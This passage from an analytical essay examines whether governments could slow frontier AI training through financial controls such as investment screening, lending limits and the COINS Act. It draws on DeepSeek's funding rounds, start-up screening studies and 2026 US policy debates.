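| Funds in third countries | Open if the fund takes no board seat, technical information or say in decisions | Open unless Americans control the fund, direct the deal or hold certain stakes in the fund |
| Private credit | Open unless a foreign lender gets a shareholder's rights | Open unless an American lender gets a shareholder's rights |
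| Supplier finance | Open, with the usual limits on foreign shareholders | Open for ordinary credit, closed to American suppliers that want shares |
| Payment in computing | Open, with the same limits | Open for ordinary contracts, closed to American suppliers that want shares |
| State capital | Open from the US government; foreign states face the usual limits | Open from the Chinese state |

Domestic investors could easily have replaced foreign ones in Anthropic's share sale. Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, leaving orders for almost six times the offering unfilled. If the government had barred foreign investors who would have bought 30% of the shares, about one dollar in twenty of the unfilled orders would have replaced their money at the same price. Many of those orders were inflated, but only a small fraction had to be genuine.

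Suppliers have a reason to invest that other investors lack, because the developer may spend the money on their products. Suppose a chipmaker keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales after manufacturing costs. If it invests $10 billion in a developer that spends the money on its chips, it gets $7 billion back as gross profit, so its $10 billion stake has cost it $3 billion. This works only if the chipmaker has chips to spare, since the stake costs the full $10 billion if it could have sold every chip to someone else for cash. Supplier finance is therefore cheapest to provide when demand for chips is weak, which is also when a developer is more likely to need it.

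A supplier that pays for shares with computing is harder to monitor, but Part 850 would still treat an American supplier's shares in a Chinese developer as an investment. The rules treat ordinary contracts differently. In answer to a question about licensing, consulting and procurement contracts, U.S. Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) states that the rules don't cover activities outside the listed kinds of investment, unless someone uses those activities to evade the rules.

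An investor that a government turns away from one company can put its money into another. If Anthropic had to refuse the Abu Dhabi fund MGX, the fund could put more into OpenAI and xAI, where it also owns stakes. Anthropic would have less to spend, but the industry as a whole might do as much training as before.

### Start-ups that lost their foreign investors

The closest evidence on replacement comes from the 2018 reform that let CFIUS review small foreign stakes, and it indicates that other investors do not always replace withheld money. *Should Governments Restrict Foreign Investments in Startups?* (Paine, Townsend and Xu, 2025) summarises a study by Paine that compared American industries covered by the reform's new filing requirement with industries outside it. Chinese venture firms funded about 39% fewer start-ups in the covered industries, relative to the others. The total number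 of start-ups that received venture funding in the covered industries fell by 10%.

Chinese investors had taken part in only about 10% of funding rounds in those industries, so losing 39% of that activity should have reduced the number of funded start-ups by about 4% if no other investors had replaced it. The actual fall was two and a half times as large, so r in the formula was about −1.6. This estimate is rough because a funding round and a funded start-up aren't the same unit, but there is no sign of replacement even with a generous allowance for error.

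Paine found several reasons. American venture firms that used to invest alongside Chinese ones cut their investment in American start-ups by about 29% relative to their investment abroad. Chinese investors had also given start-ups access to the Chinese market, and biotech companies with Chinese backers were 22% more likely to register drug trials in China. Start-ups that had lost a Chinese backer found it harder to raise their next round, especially if a long time had passed since the last one, because new investors had little else to judge them by.

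Paine and colleagues also describe Kateeva, a California company that made printers for manufacturing display screens. It raised $88 million in 2016 from a group led by Chinese investors, after American venture firms had lost interest in businesses that needed so much equipment. American investors had the money but preferred software. Withheld funding can therefore go unreplaced because no other investor wants the deal, even when plenty of money is available.

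European evidence is consistent with this. *Investment Screening and Venture Capital* (Eichenauer, Köppl and Köppl-Turyna, 2025) studies cross-border venture deals in Europe from 2007 until the pandemic. For each pair of investing and receiving countries, it compares the change in deals after the receiving country began screening a sector with the change in sectors and country pairs without screening. Screening reduced the number of deals by about 21%. Late-stage deals, which are larger and more often need foreign money, fell by about 37%, while early-stage deals did not clearly change. The same test applied to deals made five years earlier found no effect, so the screened sectors were probably not already in decline.

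Governments blocked only about 1% of the deals they screened in the EU. Eichenauer and colleagues attribute most of the decline in deals to legal costs and uncertainty. They could not test whether investors inside the EU filled the gap, but they doubt it because European start-ups already struggle to raise money for growth. The number of deals fell by 21%, but deals in screened sectors became larger, so the amount of money invested probably fell by less.

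The effect depended heavily on where the investors came from. Deals that included an investor from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by roughly 59%, while deals from within the OECD fell by less, and that drop was only weakly statistically significant. *Selective Scrutiny*, which examined technology takeovers from 2013 to 2023, likewise found that Chinese companies sharply reduced their American acquisitions after the 2018 reform, while buyers from allied countries were much less affected. Beijing had tightened its own limits on buying companies abroad in 2016, so the American reform may not be the only cause of the Chinese decline.

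Frontier developers differ from these start-ups in ways that make withheld money easier to replace. Every large investor already knows Anthropic and OpenAI, so the others learn little from the loss of one backer. Legal fees high enough to prevent a $3 million investment are trivial in a $3 billion one. In yearly data, Eichenauer and colleagues also found no clear fall in deals that included a strategic investor, meaning one interested in a particular technology as well as a financial return. The chip and cloud companies that fund frontier developers are strategic investors.

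The start-up results matter more for companies that might reach the frontier later. A small developer that fails to raise its second round never trains a large model, so the leading developers face slightly less competition.

### Loans that moved away from banks

Borrowers have had more success replacing loans that regulators restrict. In March 2013, American bank regulators issued guidance on leveraged lending, or loans to companies that already owe a lot. They warned banks that total debt above six times a borrower's yearly earnings, before interest, tax and depreciation, raised concerns in most industries.

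*Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) found that the largest and most closely supervised banks cut leveraged lending most, but only after regulators clarified their expectations in late 2014. Non-bank lenders then took over some of the business the banks gave up. They also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the new loans, so some bank money may still have reached the same borrowers indirectly.

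A rule that discouraged banks from lending to data centres would probably have the same result, and faster. In 2013 non-bank lenders had to expand into a business that banks dominated, whereas today they already hold more than $200 billion of loans to AI-related companies, according to the BIS economists. To stop bank money from reaching data centres through private credit funds, supervisors would have to check what the funds do with the money they borrow from banks.

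### Investors who refuse to hold the shares

Pension funds, universities and churches have also withheld money, selling shares in companies they objected to in the hope of making it more expensive for those companies to raise capital. The campaign against apartheid was one of the largest of these efforts. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined share prices around announcements of political pressure and corporate withdrawals from South Africa. They found little discernible effect on the value of companies with operations there, or on South African markets. Other investors bought the shares at nearly the same price.

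Berk and van Binsbergen estimate in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that American investors who avoid companies on social grounds raise those companies' cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. Such investors would have to own more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise it by a full percentage point.

A few very large companies are a harder case, because the investors who remain have to hold a lot of one kind of risk. In a standard portfolio model of the sort that Berk and van Binsbergen use, the increase in the return that investors demand is

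Δ = e × m × v × (1 − ρ²) × b ÷ (1 − b)

Here e is the extra return that investors expect from shares over safe assets, m is the targeted companies' share of the stock market, and b is the fraction of wealth whose owners refuse to hold those companies' shares. The variance of the targeted companies' returns is v times the market's, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies.

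Suppose frontier developers and their parent companies make up 10% of the market, e is 5%, v is 2.25 and ρ is 0.7. If investors with a fifth of all wealth refuse to hold the shares, Δ is 0.14 percentage points. If investors with half of all wealth refuse, Δ is 0.57 points, and it passes 5 points only when those refusing hold nine-tenths. Even a 5-point rise from an 8.5% cost of capital would require a developer's chips to earn only about 14% more, if the developer recovers their cost over five years.

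So the result carries over, though with more force than it had against South Africa. The model leaves out private funding, where a developer negotiates with a few dozen investors and losing three or four could matter a lot. It may also understate the cost of lasting disapproval. In *The Price of Sin*, Hong and Kacperczyk (2009) found that shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, which many institutions avoid, earned more than comparable shares, apparently because investors needed extra return to hold them.

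### Whether know-how matters more than money

Americans once supplied a significant share of the money for Chinese AI. In *U.S. Outbound Investment into Chinese AI Companies*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Weinstein and Luong (2023) found that American investors took part in 401 deals between 2015 and 2021, about 17% of all deals. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of what Chinese AI companies raised in that period. That figure includes what other investors put into the same rounds, so the American share was well below 37%.

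Part 850 now bans some of these deals, and Treasury has received few notices of the others, so the American share has probably fallen a long way.

The U.S. Treasury argues in *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the proposal that led to Part 850, that American investments are "often more valuable than the capital alone" because they also bring intangible benefits: standing and prominence, managerial help, contacts with investors and skilled staff, access to markets, and easier access to further funding. Treasury never claimed that China would run out of money, and it wrote the rules to cover investments likely to bring both money and these benefits.

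The rule's focus on advice and contacts explains exceptions that would otherwise look like mistakes. Someone who buys listed shares in Hong Kong doesn't advise the company's managers, and neither does a bank that makes an ordinary loan. If a Chinese developer replaces a California venture fund's money with a loan from a state bank, Treasury can still say the rule worked, because the developer lost the fund's advice and contacts. If the goal were smaller training runs, the rule would have failed, because the developer still has the money.

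The biotech companies that gained access to China through Chinese investors show that a backer can open a market, as Treasury says. Technical knowledge, however, seems to flow mostly towards the investor. Paine and colleagues report that after a foreign company invested in an American start-up, patenting in the same field increased in the investor's home country, and that the effect was two to three times the average when the investor was Chinese. Qiu's *Venture Capital Networks and Cross-Border Startup Knowledge Spillovers* found that after a foreign company's first deal with an American venture firm, American organisations became 18% more likely to cite the company's existing patents, while citations from other countries did not change.

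On that evidence, an American who invests in a Chinese AI company may learn more than they teach, and a ban removes that chance to learn. But patent citations can't measure managerial help or prestige, so they test only part of Treasury's claim.

Part 850 has gaps even as a limit on know-how. A Chinese developer can hire an American consultant under an ordinary contract, unless the parties use it to evade the rules. It can also employ Americans, who may accept company shares as part of their pay. An engineer who spends three years at a developer probably passes on more know-how than a venture capitalist who attends four board meetings a year.

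### DeepSeek

DeepSeek had no American investors, so s in the formula was zero. For years it rejected outside funding, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for most of its work through his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer. It built the models that startled investors in early 2025 without a foreign backer's money, advice or reputation. It did depend on foreign chips, which fall under export controls.

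In 2026 DeepSeek's costs outgrew what the hedge fund could pay. In April the company was considering raising at least $300 million at a $10 billion valuation, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. By June it had raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Liang committed 20 billion of that, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion, as The Business Times' *China’s DeepSeek to raise fresh capital at US$74 billion valuation* reports. China's national AI fund also took part.

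DeepSeek did not announce the round, and some of the best public evidence about it comes from a filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker. Korrun had invested in a fund that bought 0.8265% of DeepSeek for 2.9 billion yuan. That price implies a valuation of about 351 billion yuan, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The Business Times' sources put the valuation at about 450 billion yuan after the investment. The two figures may not be comparable, because Korrun's filing doesn't include the rights that came with the shares.

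DeepSeek held a larger round in the autumn and increased its target at least twice, from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion and then to about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Company registry changes later confirmed the round, and World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* gives the total as 105.5 billion yuan, at a valuation of 615.5 billion. The 31 new partners in DeepSeek's investment vehicle include Tencent, CATL, China Mobile and China Telecom. State capital supplied more than a fifth of the money.

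The two rounds together come to about $23 billion, more than 300 times the revenue DeepSeek had reported by July. In about five months, investors removed the financial limit that DeepSeek's sales had suggested. None of the investors named in these reports is American.

In the June round, outside investors got no votes and agreed not to sell for five years, with an exception for the state AI fund, which kept its voting rights. World Journal reports that investors in the autumn had almost no room to negotiate and received little information. A company that can impose such terms doesn't need its investors' advice, which weakens the know-how argument, at least for the strongest developers.

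DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding*. If each chip had the peak speed of Huawei's older 910C, roughly 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and achieved a quarter of that in training, the site could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is about 75 times the training compute of DeepSeek's V3 model. When such a run could happen now depends mostly on how fast Huawei can deliver chips.

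American investors might well have wanted to join these rounds, and Part 850, or the fear of it, may have kept them out. If so, Chinese investors fully replaced them, but a state fund now holds votes that a foreign venture firm might otherwise have held. When the United States withholds American money, it also gives up any influence and information that would have come with it.

DeepSeek's record funding round does not show that every company can replace the money withheld from it. *China is turning away from a private-led system*, an opinion article in Science|Business, argues that China lost foreign venture capitalists and their advice on how to grow, partly because Beijing insisted on Chinese ownership of strategic companies, and that its venture investment is now lower than Europe's. Investors with less to spend may concentrate it on the companies most likely to succeed, so one company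 can raise a record round while funding shrinks for the rest.

State money has filled some of the gap. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) compares Chinese industries more and less exposed to the trade war with the United States. Independent venture funds invested less in the more exposed industries, partly because they expected fewer chances to sell their stakes at a profit. Government funds kept investing at the same rate and provided more follow-on finance. Stock markets are another source of money. The Decoder's *Chinese AI startups beat Silicon Valley to the public markets* reports that the developers Z.ai and MiniMax each sought more than $500 million in their Hong Kong listings, and that investors ordered several times as many MiniMax shares as were on offer.

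### When there is too little other money

The strongest objection to all this is the size of the sums. DeepSeek's autumn round set a record for a Chinese AI company but was only about an eighth of the $122 billion that OpenAI announced in March. OpenAI was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion more at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *DeepSeek nears $12 billion funding as investors bet big on AI* (2026). Anthropic has to pay $447.5 billion for computing by the end of 2030, more than twice the private credit that the BIS economists counted for all AI-related companies.

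Whether money on that scale can be replaced depends on which investors are shut out. If the United States barred Gulf funds from investing in American developers, American investors and suppliers could cover the loss, as the orders for Anthropic's shares suggest. If it restricted American institutions as well, no other group of investors could supply hundreds of billions of dollars within a few years. Existing American controls fall far short of restricting both groups.

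A restriction would affect developers in smaller markets sooner. European start-ups get much of their late-stage funding from investors outside the EU, so a European government that blocked those investors could hold back a national developer far more easily than the US government could hold back OpenAI, though few European governments would want to.

Money can also be available at a higher cost, which discourages investment without any ban. *National Security Policies and Corporate Investment* argues that when CFIUS denies approval for a takeover, foreign buyers make fewer bids for similar companies, which lowers those companies' share prices and reduces their investment. In AI, a higher cost of capital would affect buildings most. A rise from 8.5% to 12% adds 9% to what chips must earn, but 27% to what a data centre paid off over 20 years must earn. Some projects would be cancelled, and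 developers would have less computing to rent a few years later.

Replacement is also least reliable in a slump. In a boom, investors compete for a place in the round, so a government changes little by excluding a few of them. In a slump, the remaining investors may take an exclusion as one more reason to leave, as American venture firms apparently did after 2018. Total funding could then fall by more than the amount withheld, at about the time when a lack of money began to limit training.

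## Whether governments would use these levers

Governments have been much more willing to adopt financial controls against foreign AI developers than against their own. Since 2023 the United States has restricted American investment in Chinese AI, first by presidential order and then by statute. Congress does not appear to have voted on any bill to limit how much money Americans may put into AI training at home.

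### How the outbound rules became law

Members of Congress first proposed screening American investment abroad in 2017 and 2018, while debating the law that widened CFIUS's powers. The proposals would have let a committee like CFIUS reject deals. Neither these proposals nor later versions with the same power passed, according to *Insight into the Senate's Outbound Investment Mechanism*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

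In July 2023 Senators Bob Casey, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, proposed a much weaker measure. Investors would have had to tell Treasury about deals in six technologies at least 14 days before closing, but Treasury could not have stopped the deals. The Senate added the measure to its annual defence bill by 91 votes to 6.

Meanwhile, the Biden administration was debating its own order. Security officials, led by National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, wanted strong restrictions, while the Treasury and Commerce departments feared that American firms would lose Chinese business to Asian and European rivals. President Biden's August 2023 order covered three technologies rather than the Senate's six, but it banned some deals outright.

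The Senate's amendment failed in the House. Patrick McHenry, the Republican chairman of the Financial Services Committee, and six of his subcommittee chairs explained their objections in a letter (House Financial Services Committee, 2023). They wrote that China was the world's largest exporter of capital and that American venture investment there had already fallen to a ten-year low. They also argued that Americans on the boards of Chinese companies gained influence and information for the United States, and that Chinese citizens would replace them if they left. They preferred sanctions on named military companies, which would cut off revenue and technology as well as investment.

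Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that companies on such lists simply change their names, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul Delivers Remarks Restricting Outbound U.S. Investment into Chinese Companies*. Speaker Mike Johnson left the amendment out of the final defence bill and told the chairmen to settle their differences, Bloomberg reported in *House Speaker Johnson Drops China Investment Curbs From Defense Bill* (2023).

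A year later Johnson and the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, both supported a version that would have put most of Biden's order into law. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, kept it out of the next defence bill, according to Semafor's *US Congress drops China investment curbs from defense bill*. Axios' *Congress slips AI China competition bills into CR* (2024) reported that negotiators then put it into a bill to keep the government funded. House leaders dropped that bill after President-elect Trump and Elon Musk attacked it, according to Brownstein's *Shutdown Averted* (2024). The replacement left out the investment rules but still failed, by 174 votes to 235, according to EY's *What to expect in Washington (December 20)* (2024).

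The Washington Times (2024) reported that Rosa DeLauro, a senior House Democrat, accused Musk of sinking the first funding bill to protect his business in China. She gave no proof that this was his motive, and the bill contained much else that he and Trump disliked.

Cornyn tried again in March 2025, introducing an outbound investment bill with twelve other sponsors. They included Schumer, as well as the Banking Committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren (Fortnam, 2025, *Cornyn offers House-crafted outbound investment bill with bipartisan support*). Andy Barr, who had signed McHenry's letter, introduced the House version. The Senate passed the measure as part of its defence bill that October. In early December Barr was still calling it "in flux", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Could Hand Beijing A Win As China Investment Crackdown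 Falters*.

The final defence act, which included the COINS Act, passed the House by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Because that law runs to about 3,000 pages, the 91 to 6 vote in 2023 is better evidence of support for investment rules, though it was for a duty to notify, not a ban.

Trump's signature came 29 months after that vote. At the trend rate of 5× a year, frontier training compute would grow nearly fifty-fold in that time. Biden's order and its regulations took effect faster, in 17 months, but compute would still grow almost tenfold over that period.

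### What the sponsors conceded, and the budget

The financial industry won several concessions. According to the law firm Covington, Congress exempted underwriters, which Treasury had refused to do in its 2024 rules. Congress also exempted ordinary bank lending and told Treasury to offer investors guidance on individual deals. Earlier drafts would have let the President freeze a Chinese company's property, but the final text only lets him stop Americans from buying significant amounts of the company's shares or debt. Congress also removed the technical definitions from the bill and left them to Treasury, which let the department later propose dropping the compute thresholds.

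The Act authorises $150 million for Treasury in each of two fiscal years, while CFIUS had about $45 million in fiscal 2025, fees included, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). If Treasury got the full sum and notices kept arriving at about 57 a year, it would have $2.6 million per notice, compared with about $130,000 per filing at CFIUS. Treasury could use that much only by searching for unreported deals, which the Act requires it to do. But the defence act only authorises the spending and provides no money, as Goss points out in *The FY26 National Defense Authorization Act*, so Congress has to vote the funds separately.

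### Why rivals' money was the easier target

Supporters of the outbound rules argued that Americans were paying for China's army. Heritage Action's *Congress*, from a conservative lobbying group, claimed that the pensions and savings of millions of Americans were financing China's military buildup. Kharon, a sanctions-risk research firm, quotes Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, on the "hard-earned money of American retirees and investors". Few voters would object to that argument, and the restrictions cost American investors little because they had already left much of the Chinese market.

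Biden's August 2023 order restricted investment in China. His October 2023 order required American developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the government, but did not restrict their funding. Trump revoked the October order on his first day in office in January 2025, but he kept the investment rules, which had taken effect 18 days earlier, and later signed them into law.

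The two kinds of limit affect the most influential groups very differently.

| Group | Limits on money for Chinese developers | Limits on money for American developers |
|---|---|---|
| National security officials | Might slow a rival | Might cost the United States its lead |
| Investors and pension savers | Small losses | Large losses, because they own the developers |
| American AI developers | Weaker competitors | Less money for training |
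| US states | Almost no effect | Fewer data centres |
| Foreign states that invest | Less competition for Chinese deals | Fewer American deals |

Sponsors of the COINS Act said they were protecting retirement savings, but the same concern is an argument against limiting AI training at home. Retirement funds hold shares in Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia, and since November they have been able to buy shares in Anthropic. A rule that shrank training budgets could lower the value of those savings.

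Security officials' worry about losing the American lead may be a weaker objection than it looks. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. Permanently halving American training compute would set American developers back about five months, most of their lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace. ChinaTalk expects Chinese developers to slow down too, since they would have less to copy, and concludes that limits on American developers' inputs would probably shrink the lead without ending it. The estimate depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, which is hard to measure.

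Developers and their backers have started to spend heavily on elections. The venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favour strict AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. The two groups disagree about safety law, but a limit on funding would probably unite their donors against it, because they all depend on that capital.

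States compete for data centres by offering tax breaks. More than thirty states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and Louisiana passed its exemption in 2024, months before Meta announced the Hyperion site. For a buyer that recovers the cost of its chips over five years, exemption from a 6% sales tax saves as much as cutting its yearly cost of capital by about 2.3 percentage points. A state could therefore offset much of the effect of a federal rule that made borrowing more expensive, and local builders and utilities would urge it to.

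The federal government is also seeking foreign investment. Its America First Investment Policy offers allies faster review, Japan has pledged $550 billion, and the UAE promised in March 2025 to invest $1.4 trillion over ten years. The administration counts these pledges as achievements, so it has little reason to bar the same investors from funding AI.

Business customers would lose the least from a slowdown. An opinion article in The National, *An AI slowdown could be exactly what businesses need* (2026), cites research that generative AI accounted for only 5.7% of working hours by August 2025, so companies still have plenty to learn about the models they already use. But companies that could tolerate slower progress have no strong reason to lobby for it.

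### Proposals to limit money at home

Senator Sanders's bill for a public fund is the closest proposal in Congress to a limit on domestic funding, because it would make it more expensive for developers to sell new shares. He has also called for a pause in building data centres, which would restrict buildings and electricity rather than funding.

Writers who want to slow AI down have mostly proposed tools other than financial controls. According to ChinaTalk, most proposals either restrict what developers use, such as compute or AI systems that do AI research, or hold finished models back for longer testing. A funding limit could enforce restrictions of the first kind, but ChinaTalk doesn't mention it.

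In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin proposes a programme for the Congress that meets in January 2027. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned with AI risk, and openly wants a slowdown. None of the measures he thinks could win votes from both parties concerns finance. They include protecting model weights from theft, tightening export controls, protecting whistleblowers and requiring incident reports.

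Financial controls may be missing because the people who understand them rarely work on AI safety, or because AI specialists have considered controlling money and found chips easier to control. Restricting money is a weak way to control AI training, which suggests that the second reason is at least part of the explanation.

### The calls for restraint in 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI research (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The statement's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171 names. The signatories did not name any tool, financial or otherwise. John Schulman, who signed the statement and is chief scientist of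 the AI company Thinking Machines, said he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Moran's report on Anthropic's listing quotes him as writing that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it provided "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Press accounts of the essay list three steps, none of which is a financial control: outside evaluators inside the companies, agreement within the industry on pace, and international cooperation.

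The delay formula shows roughly what his year or two would require if a government relied on funding alone. At 5× annual growth, a one-year delay needs a lasting 80% cut in training compute, and a two-year delay needs a 96% cut. A freeze on training budgets would be less severe at first, but it would have to last about 16 months to cause a one-year delay and 32 months to cause a two-year delay. These figures assume that funding determines the size of the training run and that no other money replaces what the government blocks.

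AI companies would struggle to slow down by agreement. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argues that a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. Competitors who agree to limit their output also risk breaking antitrust law. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026), written by three lawyers, advises companies on reducing that risk. A legal limit on spending would solve both problems, because it would bind every company at once without requiring an agreement between them.

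In late September Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". On 29 September the White House published an executive order and a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

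Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set deadlines. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor for model safety by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported commitments concerns how much a company may raise or spend.

Financial controls could still give the accord some force. Most signatories have listed shares, so a company that falsely told investors it was complying could face a lawsuit if the falsehood was material. Lenders could also ask for the auditor's report before paying out a loan. The White House has not proposed either approach.

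### The votes in Congress

Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, by Wiblin's count. If every Democrat agreed, a bill to regulate AI would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so it would need 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably possible, but overriding a veto would be very hard at today's level of concern.

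Wiblin also cites polls in which 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. But voters who want slower AI may not want controls on investors. Marsha Blackburn, one of the Republican senators he names as pressing for action on AI, was among the six senators who voted against the 2023 notification rule, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate mostly unified on China provisions despite NDAA fights*.

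Congress can avoid a veto fight by adding measures to bills that have to pass, as it did with the COINS Act. This also lets a few leaders remove a measure quietly. Between December 2023 and December 2024, party leaders took outbound investment rules that both parties supported out of two defence bills and a funding bill.

Congress can hold hearings without passing a bill. Wiblin suggests requiring developers to testify under oath about which models they are training and how much compute they are using. This testimony would give the government better information about the scale of training than Anthropic's listing documents do.

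### Legal authority and how long it lasts

Biden's investment order relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The act lets a president who has declared an emergency block dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. It covers an American fund buying shares in a Beijing company but not one buying shares in an American developer, so limiting domestic investment would almost certainly require a new law.

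Governments can act quickly under emergency powers, but courts or a new administration can undo those actions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The ruling didn't concern the power to block transactions, but it showed that the court will not accept every use of the statute. Matthew Rabinowitz, a lawyer at Pillsbury, says in *COINS Act*, an article on Military.com, that Congress passed the act partly so that new administrations couldn't undo the rules at will.

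The COINS Act expires seven years after enactment, in December 2032, unless Congress renews it. A venture fund usually lasts about ten years, so one that starts in 2027 could outlive the Act's ban. The programme's existence is fairly secure, but its effect on AI depends on who runs Treasury, which can narrow the rules by issuing new ones. If the Act lapsed, a president could return to emergency powers because, as HSF Kramer notes, the Act leaves them intact.

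An investor could sue to block the proposed ban on investing in any Chinese AI developer. Federal judges stopped deferring in 2024 to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and the Act requires Treasury to adopt "the least burdensome alternative that achieves regulatory objectives". But that requirement applies only as far as practicable, and Congress expressly left the technical details to the department. The challenge would probably fail unless Treasury gave poor reasons for covering phone apps.

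### The cost to American markets

Controls can also push business to other financial centres. CSIS reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association warned in 2023 that broad restrictions imposed by the United States alone would weaken American chip companies. European funds can still buy stakes in Chinese companies that American funds can't.

The largest American developers can make only a weak threat to leave. Anthropic's public offering raised $81.3 billion before the underwriters bought extra shares, while all new listings in Hong Kong, the busiest market for them in 2025, raised about $37 billion that year. A rule modelled on the outbound programme would also apply to American investors wherever they bought shares, so a pension fund couldn't avoid it by buying in London. A start-up that needs $500 million could move much more easily, so the United States might lose the next generation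 of developers even if it kept the current one.

### What joint action would need

In 2023 only South Korea and Taiwan had systems for screening investment abroad, according to Reason's *Both Parties Agree*. That May the G7 said such measures might be useful, and the European Commission recommended them soon afterwards. Progress since then has been slow, and the Commission's 2025 request for a review of past investments is not binding. The COINS Act requires Treasury to work with allied governments and report to Congress on that work every year.

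A joint limit on funding for frontier AI training would require much more than matching lists of Chinese companies. Governments would have to agree on which developers it covered and on a measure of training compute that every regulator could check. The limit would have to cover shares, private credit and payment in computing power. The Gulf states and Singapore would also have to join, since their funds have money to invest and would gain most by staying out.

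The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, is a possible model. The G7 created it in 1989 without a treaty. Its members assess one another. Banks treat the countries on its public lists as riskier, which puts pressure on governments that never joined. It published its first list of uncooperative countries eleven years after it began.

China could limit its own developers' funding more easily than the United States could, since it controls state capital and can hold up foreign listings. Outsiders would find it hard to check whether China had done so, as DeepSeek's unannounced funding round showed.

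### How quickly this could change

Financial laws have sometimes passed very quickly. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001. It required banks to verify their customers' identities and report more of the activity they saw. Many of its banking provisions came from bills that Congress had failed to pass earlier, so the drafts were ready. In 2008 the House passed a $700 billion bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers failed and four days after rejecting an earlier version.

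Wiblin expects something similar after a serious AI incident, such as an attack on infrastructure or a system that nobody can fully shut down. He thinks willingness to act could rise tenfold or a hundredfold, and that the public might come to want interference with AI companies for its own sake. He therefore advises drafting good laws now. His figures are guesses, but the two precedents support his advice.

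He also expects campaigners to unite around a simple demand to ban superintelligence. Lawmakers responding to that demand would probably forbid the training itself instead of restricting its funding. Financial rules could then help enforce the ban. For instance, if financing a forbidden run were a crime, lenders and insurers would have their own reasons to check what a developer was doing.

A credit crisis would favour financial controls more directly. Since 2010 the Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans only through programmes open to many borrowers, so a rescue of one or two developers would probably need a vote in Congress, which could attach conditions. By then, money would be the main limit on training, and developers would have few other lenders. In 2009, as the main lender to General Motors, the US government rejected the company's recovery plan, forced out its chief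 executive and made it close brands and factories. A government with that much power over a developer could set the size of its next training run.

A government that rescued an AI developer might not want to restrict its training. The US government shrank General Motors so that the company would survive and could repay the public. A developer's rescuers could decide to let training continue for the same reasons, because a developer without a new model soon loses its customers. Lawmakers would probably ask for jobs, limits on pay and a share of the profits, as they did with the banks, unless an incident had also frightened them.
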